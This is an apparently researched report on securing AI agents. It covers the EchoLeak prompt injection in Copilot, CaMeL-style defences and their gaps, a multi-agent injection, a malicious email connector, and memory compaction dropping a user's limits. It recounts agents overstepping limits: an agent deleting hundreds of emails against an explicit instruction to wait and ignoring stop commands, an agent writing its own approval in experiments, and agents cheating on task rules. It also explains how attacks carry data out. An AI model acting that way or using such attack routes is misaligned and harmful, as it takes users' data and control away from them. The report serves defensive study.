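The flaw could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved documents. Microsoft's record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists an official fix. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because its scorers did not count harm beyond the vulnerable component. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes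 Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use.

Microsoft runs the service, so customers did not need to do anything to get the fix. But this also meant that a company could not compare the repaired version with the old one, or find either the flaw or the fix in its own change records. An attack also required no change to Copilot's code, prompts or permissions, only the addition of one email to its data.

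A test of the model alone would have missed part of the fault, because the data left through the browser. Testers could put an invented secret in a test mailbox, send it email from outside, ask Copilot ordinary questions and record every network request. If the secret appears in a request to an outside server, the system has failed. This test can expose the fault only if the testers can write an email that succeeds. To avoid that problem, they can assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, feed the display code every form of link and image it accepts, and check that none sends data outside. This second test needs no language model and covers every injection that uses this route, however the attacker words it.

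EchoLeak's attack route was familiar enough to justify work on designs that separate data from decisions. Willison (2025) described it as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Each attack targeted a system that combined private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

### Why document permissions did not protect the answer

Suppose a finance manager is allowed to read a salary file. Copilot works with the manager's access rights, so it is also allowed to read the file, and each document passes its permission check. The file's contents leak without the attacker opening it, through an answer that Copilot writes for the manager while the attacker's email is in its context.

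Permission to read a file doesn't determine where text derived from it may be sent. When employees can read salaries and write emails, their employer relies on their judgement not to put salaries in emails where they don't belong. Copilot had the same permissions but could not be relied on to make that judgement. Ravia calls the result a "scope violation", in which untrusted text directs a model to private data without the user's consent.

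Narrower permissions limit the damage. Microsoft (2025) recommends sensitivity labels, which a company can use to keep chosen files away from Copilot. But if Copilot cannot read the salary file, it cannot answer the manager's legitimate questions about salaries.

Microsoft divides the remaining defences into two groups. *Probabilistic* defences make an attack less likely to succeed. For example, the harness can mark outside text with special characters and tell the model not to obey it, or a classifier can search incoming text for injections. *Deterministic* defences prevent a particular result whatever the model does, for example by blocking the links that carry data out. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but knows of none that can reliably detect an injection.

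Willison considers a detector that stops 99% of attacks inadequate for security. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Detection is still worth having against common attacks, although EchoLeak's email got past a classifier built to detect prompt injections. Microsoft (2026) says that since July 2026 its email security product has, by default for customers on certain plans, quarantined messages identified with high confidence as prompt injections.

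### CaMeL's plan, labels and checks

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what any text from outside can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. It extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023.

A first model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails, documents or tool results. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line, calls the tools and stores the results in variables. The planner never receives the contents of these variables.

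When a step requires a model to read outside text, the interpreter calls a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address. An injection may make this model return a wrong value, but the model cannot start an action.

That was roughly Willison's design, and DeepMind's researchers found a weakness in it. Even when the plan is sound, an outsider's text can supply the address and cause a document to be sent to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

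Suppose a support worker at the shop asks the refund assistant to send a return label for order 4127 to the address in the customer's latest email. The planner might write this:

```
message = latest_email(order=4127)
address = ask_quarantined(
    "Where should the label go?", message, EmailAddress)
label   = make_return_label(order=4127)
send_email(to=address, attachment=label)
```

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
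|---|---|---|
| message | The customer, so untrusted | Shop staff and the customer |
| address | Derived from the message, so also untrusted | Shop staff and the customer |
| label | The shop's own system | Shop staff and the customer |

The return label shows the customer's home address, so the shop's policy allows it to be sent only to people permitted to read it. If the recipient's email address matches the one on the order, the email is sent. If the customer's message includes an old exchange with the courier, the quarantined model might pick the courier's email address by mistake. The plan would stay the same, but the recipient would fail the check, and the interpreter would prompt the support worker to approve or correct the address. An attacker's address would fail for the same reason, so the policy does not need to distinguish attacks from mistakes.

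### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) splits CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first, *control-flow integrity*, means the system can take only actions allowed by a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that every tool call must satisfy the stated policies.

Outside text can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If a plan refunds the customer when the headphones are faulty and otherwise refers the case to staff, a customer can get the refund by saying the headphones are faulty, whether or not that is true.

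The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't protect someone who pastes in an attacker's text as their own instruction. Tools must do what their descriptions say, and an update to a tool package can change what a tool does. Somebody must also write policies that cover the relevant harm and keep them current. If a policy often requires approval, people may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such policies.

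The interpreter must also track labels correctly, and CaMeL's version has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe one that computer scientists have known about for decades. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as dependent on the balance. But anyone who sees that the variable is still "yes" can infer that the balance is high. Code that retries a blocked plan creates another gap, which can leak one bit of a secret per attempt. These gaps are harder to exploit than EchoLeak was, because an outsider cannot write CaMeL's plans. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels cover every flow. Garby and colleagues built a separate system that has such proofs, checked by computer.

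CaMeL might not have stopped EchoLeak without an extra policy. Suppose its plan was to search the company's documents, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the summary. The outsider's email could not add a step to this plan, but it could still cause the quarantined model to put private data into a link or image in the summary. The browser would then send the data out while displaying the summary. The summary's labels would show that it combined internal files with outside mail, so a policy could remove its links and images, but only if the designers treated displaying it as an action that needs a check.

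Labels and policies also cannot show whether content is true. Suppose the support worker asks the assistant to summarise the customer's email for the accounts department, and the quarantined model writes that the customer is owed 180 dollars instead of 80. An injection or an ordinary error could have caused this. The summary has the correct labels and goes to the right people, so every check passes. The expired return policy in the previous section would also pass, because it is one of the shop's own documents.

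### Security and completed tasks

Most evaluations of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles office work, banking, team chat and travel bookings. It has 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals, with the attacker's instructions appearing in the data that tools return. Pairing each task with every attack goal in its area gives 949 test cases. Testers count successful attacks and completed tasks separately.

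DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support this claim for security. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and 629 attack cases. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the harmless tasks (30%) and 195 of the tasks under attack (31%). SecureClaw's own design completed 59 of the harmless tasks and 356 of those under attack, but a few attacks succeeded.

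Developers of a rival system have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so 30% may understate what it can do. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a full description of the format of each tool's results. An ordinary agent can work out the format from a result, but CaMeL's planner must write code to handle results it will never see. Many failures occur because these descriptions are missing.

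A stronger planner also helps. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had excluded another 29 tasks that no system could complete as written.

These tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they included the effect of planning in advance but not the effect of refused calls. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. That suite has only 16 harmless tasks, and stricter or looser policies would give different results. A company should be wary of combining usefulness results measured without policies with the protection CaMeL offers when policies are on.

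Some tasks don't fit the design. If the support worker asks the assistant to do whatever a customer's email requests, the planner cannot know the steps without reading the email. CaMeL also took much longer than simpler defences based on prompts or filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

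| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL clearly benefited GPT-4.1. The test could not show a benefit for GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large study. The main argument for using CaMeL with such a model is therefore how it is designed. A low score for Flash Lite may have little to do with security, because the model completed only 28% of the harmless tasks and could have been too weak to carry out some of the attacks.

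### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

When every agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all did so because each agent trusted the request it received, even though that request may come from another agent and contain outside text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, but the database agent and the coordinator followed the same plans as without it. However, the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request. The planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

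All three agents met the definition of control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that whenever an organisation arranges two or more flexible agents in this way and any tool returns untrusted data, there is some request that would let the data alter a plan. The proof does not show that such requests are common, and attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on average, but an attacker would look for them.

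Their repair, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data between agents as well as within each one. The coordinator's request to the notification agent may contain only trusted text. The summary travels separately, with its labels, and the receiving planner can refer to it by name but cannot read it. The interpreter rejects any request that breaks this rule. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate with multi-CaMeL was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

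A different gap opens between successive tool calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL's policies consider only one call at a time. A policy that allows refunds of up to 100 dollars would therefore approve both refunds for the 150-dollar jacket described earlier. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every state the program could reach and searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule. For the jacket, the rule could be:

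AG ( second_refund → staff_approved )

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids a second refund without approval. If the search finds a path that breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and tries again before any money moves. The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also checks one plan at a time, so it would miss a customer who got 100 dollars in one conversation and 50 in another. Counting refunds per order in the tool's code, as suggested earlier, would catch this.

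### Workflows that developers write in advance

CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each request, so nobody can test that program before release. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that developers write the program themselves whenever a task has a known structure. Ordinary code then controls the order of steps, the loops and the stopping point. It calls the model only for steps that need language or judgement.

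Their example is a task that reads eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model in charge of the loop may read one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in code visits all eight every time. They argue that a better model makes fewer of these errors but still makes some, and that the errors accumulate. If a model chooses the right next step 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. Models often recover, so that figure is too pessimistic.

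Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's graphical interface. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best system scored 80.4%. The researchers took these leaderboard scores as published and did not rerun the agents. Their own agent may also differ in its prompts and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 14.7-point gain with the same model comes from having code control the loop.

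The advantage for testing is easier to establish. In the workflow version of the refund assistant, the model only judges whether the policy covers a return, and it may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A test can replace the model with a fixed answer and check what the code does next. Three answers, three refund totals (below, at and above the limit) and two order histories (with and without an earlier refund) give 18 combinations. Engineers can run all 18 in well under a second and get the same result each time, whereas they could only sample the behaviour of a model that controlled the whole process.

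But code control does not by itself defend against prompt injection. Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool within a step. If one step can read a customer's email, look up private records and send messages, it has everything EchoLeak needed. The shop would have to withhold tools from that step, as CaMeL does with its quarantined model, and check where the step's output goes.

A fixed workflow also handles only what its developers foresaw. A customer might ask to exchange the headphones, have the new pair sent to a different address and use a gift card for the difference. An agent with the right tools might manage all this, but the workflow would pass the customer to staff. Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory work without a known structure may be better under a model's control. Designers often give up this flexibility on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing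 LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs are meant to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The shop would probably accept this restriction for refunds, since its staff can handle unusual cases and a wrong payment costs money. A research assistant with the same restriction might be of little use.

Even with the workflow in code, the shop still has to test the model's answer. The 18 tests confirm what happens after a "yes", but not whether "yes" was right. To check that, the shop needs to run the model several times on each of a set of real cases that experienced staff have judged. It could also take a case that the policy does not cover and add a line to the customer's message claiming that a manager has already approved the return. If that changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", the code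 will pay the refund.

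## Tools: an email connector that changed after adoption

CaMeL's protection depends on each tool behaving as described. An email tool called postmark-mcp stopped doing so with a new version in September 2025. Its name, input format and replies stayed the same, so an agent using it had no sign of the change.

### How a tool reaches the model

The tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside programs. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to give models access to calendars, documents and other systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A developer writes one connector, called an MCP server, and any harness that supports the protocol can use it. The server may be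 a package on the company's own computer or a service that someone else runs.

Suppose the shop installs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server so that the refund assistant can email customers. The harness requests the server's list of tools and puts their definitions in the model's context. Under the MCP specification, a definition has a name, an input format and, optionally, a description. The name and description affect whether the model chooses the tool. The input format determines what the model must supply, and any notes on its fields act as further instructions.

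When the model requests the tool, the server's code determines what happens. If that code returns text saying that an email was sent, the assistant will tell the customer so. The returned text can also contain a prompt injection.

A server's list of tools may change. The specification recommends that the server announce such changes but does not require it. As of March 2026, the programs that connect to MCP servers did not alert users when a tool's definition changed, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol.

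### One added line

Postmark sends emails for other businesses. It had an MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the fault, an outside developer copied Postmark's code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. The files still credited the original author, a Postmark employee according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

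The first version of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September 2025, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September. It added a line of code that blind-copied each message to an address at giftshop.club. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found no other notable difference. OSV's public malicious-package record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

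By Snyk's dates, all the clean versions of the tool came out within about two days, so the number of versions was poor evidence that anyone had relied on it for long. Koi, however, emphasises that the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions, and warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious.

Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then found the line of code responsible. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package, and it was gone from npm by 25 September. Versions already installed remained on users' computers and could keep blind-copying emails.

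Postmark responded that it had not developed or authorised the package and that its own service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The number of victims is much less certain than the fault. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which includes the clean versions. Koi assumed that 20% of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and treated each as a separate organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses, and they could easily be too high, because one company may download a package many times, security scanners download packages without using them, and the server would not start without a working Postmark key. Infosecurity Magazine reports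 the base as 15,000 users, which looks like a slip, because 20% of that would be 3,000 organisations.

Koi's statement that the package copied every email also seems too broad. In the code for version 1.0.18, the `sendEmail` tool adds the blind copy, but `sendEmailWithTemplate`, which fills in a stored template, does not. A company that tested only the second tool would have missed the blind copy.

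### Checking for effects that should not happen

No user has published the tests they ran on postmark-mcp, but the changed version could pass an ordinary test. Suppose the shop has the assistant email a return label to a test customer. The label arrives, and the tool returns a success message with the recipient and subject, as the clean version did. A person or model grading the run would see a completed task.

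Asking a person to approve each email would not have helped either. The MCP specification advises harnesses to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent leaks. Here the inputs listed only the intended recipient, and the server's code added another afterwards.

Tests like these check that the required effect occurred. They also need to check that nothing else did:

required effects ⊆ observed effects ⊆ allowed effects

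The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". For the return label, an email to the customer is the only required effect and the only allowed one. The observed effects are that email and another to giftshop.club, so the first half of the condition holds and the second fails.

The shop can observe all the effects by replacing Postmark's service with a stand-in that records each complete request. The test then compares every recipient, including those in the copy and blind-copy fields, with the recipient in the tool call. This test needs no language model, and version 1.0.16 would fail it on the first ordinary email. The same principle applies to other tools. For example, a test of the refund tool should compare the whole payment record before and after the call, not just look for the expected refund.

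Recording only which computers the connector contacted would not have revealed the copying, because the connector contacted Postmark, as it was supposed to, and Postmark's servers delivered the extra copy. For the same reason, blocking giftshop.club on the company's network, as Snyk advised, would not have stopped these copies.

A more careful attacker could have copied only messages about password resets, or waited a month before copying anything, and a test before release would probably have missed it. The shop can therefore make the same comparison in live use by putting a small program between the connector and Postmark to reject any recipient who was not in the tool call. That program, rather than the connector, should hold the Postmark key so that the connector cannot bypass it.

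### When only the description changes

A supplier can also change a tool's description without changing its code, as in the earlier example of a refund tool whose new description mentioned shipping. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) measured how strongly wording can affect a model's choice between tools that do exactly the same thing. When researchers added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible", GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the tool with the original description. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven.

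The models had only the wording to choose by, so the effect would probably be smaller if one tool suited the task better. Both models are also old by late 2026. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) likewise found that a server with an improved description had an advantage over four with unchanged ones, but notes that the description's length may explain part of it.

Even a smaller effect could matter to the shop. Suppose the assistant has a carefully checked tool for emailing customers and a marketing connector that can also send email. The marketing supplier adds a boastful sentence to the connector's description, and some refund emails start going out through the connector. Tests of both tools still pass because neither tool's code has changed. To catch this, the shop has to run the assistant's usual tasks several times with each version of the description, with all its other tools available,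 and compare the tool calls and their inputs.

Such edits needn't be malicious. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions, but openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare among published servers.

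### When the change is somewhere else

A connector often passes requests to a service that another company runs. That service can change while the shop's copy of the connector, including its description, stays the same.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers. They fixed the servers' versions and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation. Three of these tools supplied weather information, which is supposed to change. A fourth recommended AWS documentation. Its results drifted until, after 55 days, they differed from the originals as much as the study's measure allowed, although the server's recorded version had not changed.

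The remaining three tools changed after a reinstallation. The servers' own versions were fixed, but a software kit they used accepted a wide range of versions of another library, so reinstalling could bring in a different one. The local code could therefore change while the server's version number stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

A server can also start sending requests to a different computer. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry, a central list of connectors. Of these, 370 had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan writes that most of these moves were surely routine, but that neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

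Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their summary, packages or remote addresses. This figure does not measure how many changes mattered, because the most common change was an edited summary, which could be a spelling correction. The registry also does not store tool definitions, so its records cannot show changes to the text that models receive.

### What each safeguard can detect

The table compares the main safeguards against the three kinds of change. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file or text, and the hash changes if the contents do.

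| Safeguard | Code changes, description does not | Description changes, code does not | Remote service changes, nothing local does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of the package and its libraries | Prevents it until the next update | Prevents it if the description is part of the package | Misses it |
| Signed definition, compared with the approved one | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Inventory of hashes, definitions and addresses, checked regularly | Detects it | Detects it | Detects only a new address |
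| Contract test of responses | Detects it if a tested response changes | Misses it | Detects it if a tested response changes |
| Contract test of all external effects | Detects it if the test triggers the effect | Misses it | Misses effects inside the remote service |

Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have protected a user until someone updated the package. But a user who first installed version 1.0.16 and pinned that would have kept the malicious line of code. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the shop still needs a way to decide when to update.

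A signature on a tool definition shows who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. In Assay, a project that signs MCP tools, the signature covers the name, description and input format but not the code, so it would have stayed valid when postmark-mcp began copying emails. Assay acknowledges that a matching hash of the definition does not make the tool safe. Users could still have blocked the impostor's package from its first version by requiring Postmark's signature. But a supplier can also sign a changed description, so the harness has to compare the new text with the text the shop approved.

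The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet include tool signing. A proposal for servers to publish a hash of every tool was still open in May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). The protocol's list of accepted changes in late November included no proposals that covered signing or versioning tool definitions. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes using signatures and detecting later changes.

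An *inventory* lists every connector, where it came from, its exact version, the keys it holds and who is responsible for it. After OSV listed the malicious package on 26 September, a company with a good inventory could have checked within minutes whether it was affected. The inventory has to be based on the installed files, because the code of version 1.0.18 reported its version to the harness as 1.0.0, and a list compiled from servers' own reports would have been wrong.

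A *contract test* sends a tool fixed requests and checks the responses against what the supplier and user have agreed. Chen and colleagues built a system that stores up to 512 requests per tool with trusted responses and compares new responses with the trusted ones. They tried it on an agent with 16 tasks, after replacing some tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. Wrong values from these tools reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The agent's task success rate was 100% either way, so it did not reveal the wrong values.

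The remaining errors came from two tools. One worked on stored data that the test requests had never created, so the requests could not reach the altered behaviour. The other accepted only seven distinct test requests, none of which revealed the change. Repeating the same requests would not have helped in either case. Because postmark-mcp's response never changed, a contract test would have caught its altered behaviour only if the test also recorded external effects.

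Renewed approval means that a person reviews a tool again after it changes. It depends on another check to detect each of the three changes. Kraishan recommends that clients ask for consent again when a remote service moves to a new host. That seems right, but if clients ask about every change, people may start approving requests automatically, as with CaMeL's policies. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its study and withdrawn another 22.1%. The shop could let automated tests handle minor updates and ask a person only about new descriptions, recipients, hosts or permissions.

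The supplier's labels are a poor reason to skip that review. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only, and some harnesses then run it without asking the user. The protocol's maintainers call these labels hints and warn that an untrusted server can supply false ones (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). They recommend network controls or isolation where a company needs a guarantee.

The shop also has to decide how often to repeat its checks on remote services. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured how quickly registry descriptions go out of date, but notes that nobody has measured how often live tools need a new scan. A daily contract test is easy to run on a tool that only looks things up, but the shop needs a test account to run one on a tool that sends emails or moves money.

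Even daily tests cannot show what a remote email service does with messages on its own computers. The service could store every message and give its staff access to them while still sending each customer the right email. The shop can ask for an independent audit and send the service less information, for example the return label without the customer's order history.

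## Memory: an inbox assistant that lost the instruction to wait

An agent's history can change what it does even when its tools, model and prompts stay the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a case on the social network X. She had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and works in the user's accounts, and it had handled a test inbox well for weeks. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue then told it to check her main inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

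According to Yue, the main inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the harness summarizes a long history to fit the context, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. The summary the agent worked from would confirm or refute this. Other causes may have contributed. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue made the request, so it may have applied the approval for that job to the new one. Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" line from the agent's instruction files, but in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't worked out that part.

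Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which the agent later wrote that it had broken Yue's instruction. That message doesn't show that the instruction was in the agent's context during the deletions, because Yue's complaint could have put it back there afterwards.

### How a summary drops a restriction

In a long session, the history eventually approaches the model's limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual rule like this:

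if ℓ(H) ≥ α · L, replace H with C(H)

H is the history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the model's limit, α a chosen fraction of that limit, and C(H) the shortened history. Most harnesses produce C(H) by asking a model to summarise the work so far. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically do this at 90% to 95% of the limit.

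Suppose a support worker tells the refund assistant to go through 400 return requests and list the ones it would refund, but not to pay any until the worker has checked the list. After 260 requests, the harness compacts the history to this:

```
Task: review 400 return requests for refunds.
Done: 260 reviewed, 31 valid (orders 4127, 4133, ...).
Next: continue from request 261.
```

Every line of the summary is true, and it contains everything the model needs to finish the review. The worker then writes "Keep going". The model now has 31 valid claims, a refund tool and no instruction to wait, so it may start issuing refunds. The payment service will accept any refund of up to 100 dollars.

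Longer histories make such losses more likely. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. One set-up kept 59% of restrictions stated at the start of a 50,000-token history, but only 36% when the history was twice as long.

### Why the test inbox passed

Wang and colleagues re-created the task with 460 emails, gpt-oss-120b as the model and an instruction almost identical to Yue's. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000. At roughly 340 tokens per email, an agent would reach that point after fewer than 300 emails. An inbox of 50 emails would take up about 17,000 tokens, so even a thousand test runs on it would never trigger compaction. Yue's weeks of success were evidence that the assistant worked with short histories, but they didn't test compaction,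 which she later blamed.

The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different neutral message each time, such as "Continue." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Five sessions shared each summary, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions. The results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't confirm it. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. In one of them it wrote an approval for itself, and in another it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

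Estimates of how often summaries lose restrictions vary widely. In the broader tests by Wang and colleagues, only 17% of restrictions survived on average. But the researchers had inserted most of them into long histories, many assembled from separate conversations, and a summary can easily omit an unrelated instruction. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions and found that 81% of the users' 269 requirements survived the next compaction. Summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, but only 6% of those about what to build.

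A test that scores only the finished work can miss a lost instruction. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints. GPT-5.4's task scores barely changed when the researchers made it compact at least 15 times per run instead of once or twice. The agent could recover its progress from files on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The missing rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction.

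Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect on behaviour directly, with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule while the full history was available, but after one compaction the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. Chen also varied which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek-V4's, though with only 15 runs each. A company that switches to a cheaper summarising model should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the main model stays the same. Chen's summaries were very short, so many products would do better than these results suggest. The share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88% when the limit was raised from 15 words to 300.

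### What outlives the session

The context lasts for one call. Compaction replaces older parts of the history with a summary for the rest of a session. The Claude Code fault was different because it cleared old reasoning without summarising it. Lasting memory stays in a database or files outside the context, and the harness or the model can bring it into later sessions. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) gives an example from a story game with over six thousand messages. After a compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 replied that it had only a brief summary and its own note files, and it guessed wrongly about one missing event.

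Lasting memory can fail at each stage of its life.

**Writing.** An agent may record something that nobody said. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that read about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. It stored a note that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000, and then told a third employee, "You will receive £20,000."

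**Storage.** Some systems periodically merge old entries to save space, and the merged entry can lose a restriction. For example, a customer of the shop might give a second address for one delivery only, and the merged profile might keep the address without that limit. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a benchmark for cases where merging drops limits on how an agent may use a source.

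**Retrieval.** A search can find a relevant entry that belongs to someone else. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a medical practice's assistant stores notes on one diabetic patient and later uses them to answer another patient's question. The search has worked as designed, because the two patients' questions are similar.

**Updating.** An old memory entry can override a correction. In an example from the same researchers, an email thread corrected a postcode, but the agent replied with the old one from its memory.

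**Deletion.** Removing an entry may leave behind copies of it or conclusions drawn from it. If a customer asks the shop to delete a note about an illness, the illness may still appear in a profile that the assistant wrote earlier. Yue had a similar problem with the "be proactive" lines, because she could not be sure she had found them all.

### Experiments on accumulated memory

These failures all involve a faulty or misplaced entry. Memory can also make an agent less safe when every entry is accurate and harmless.

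Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. The model's weights did not change. Before the repairs, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests and carried out 0.6%. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.

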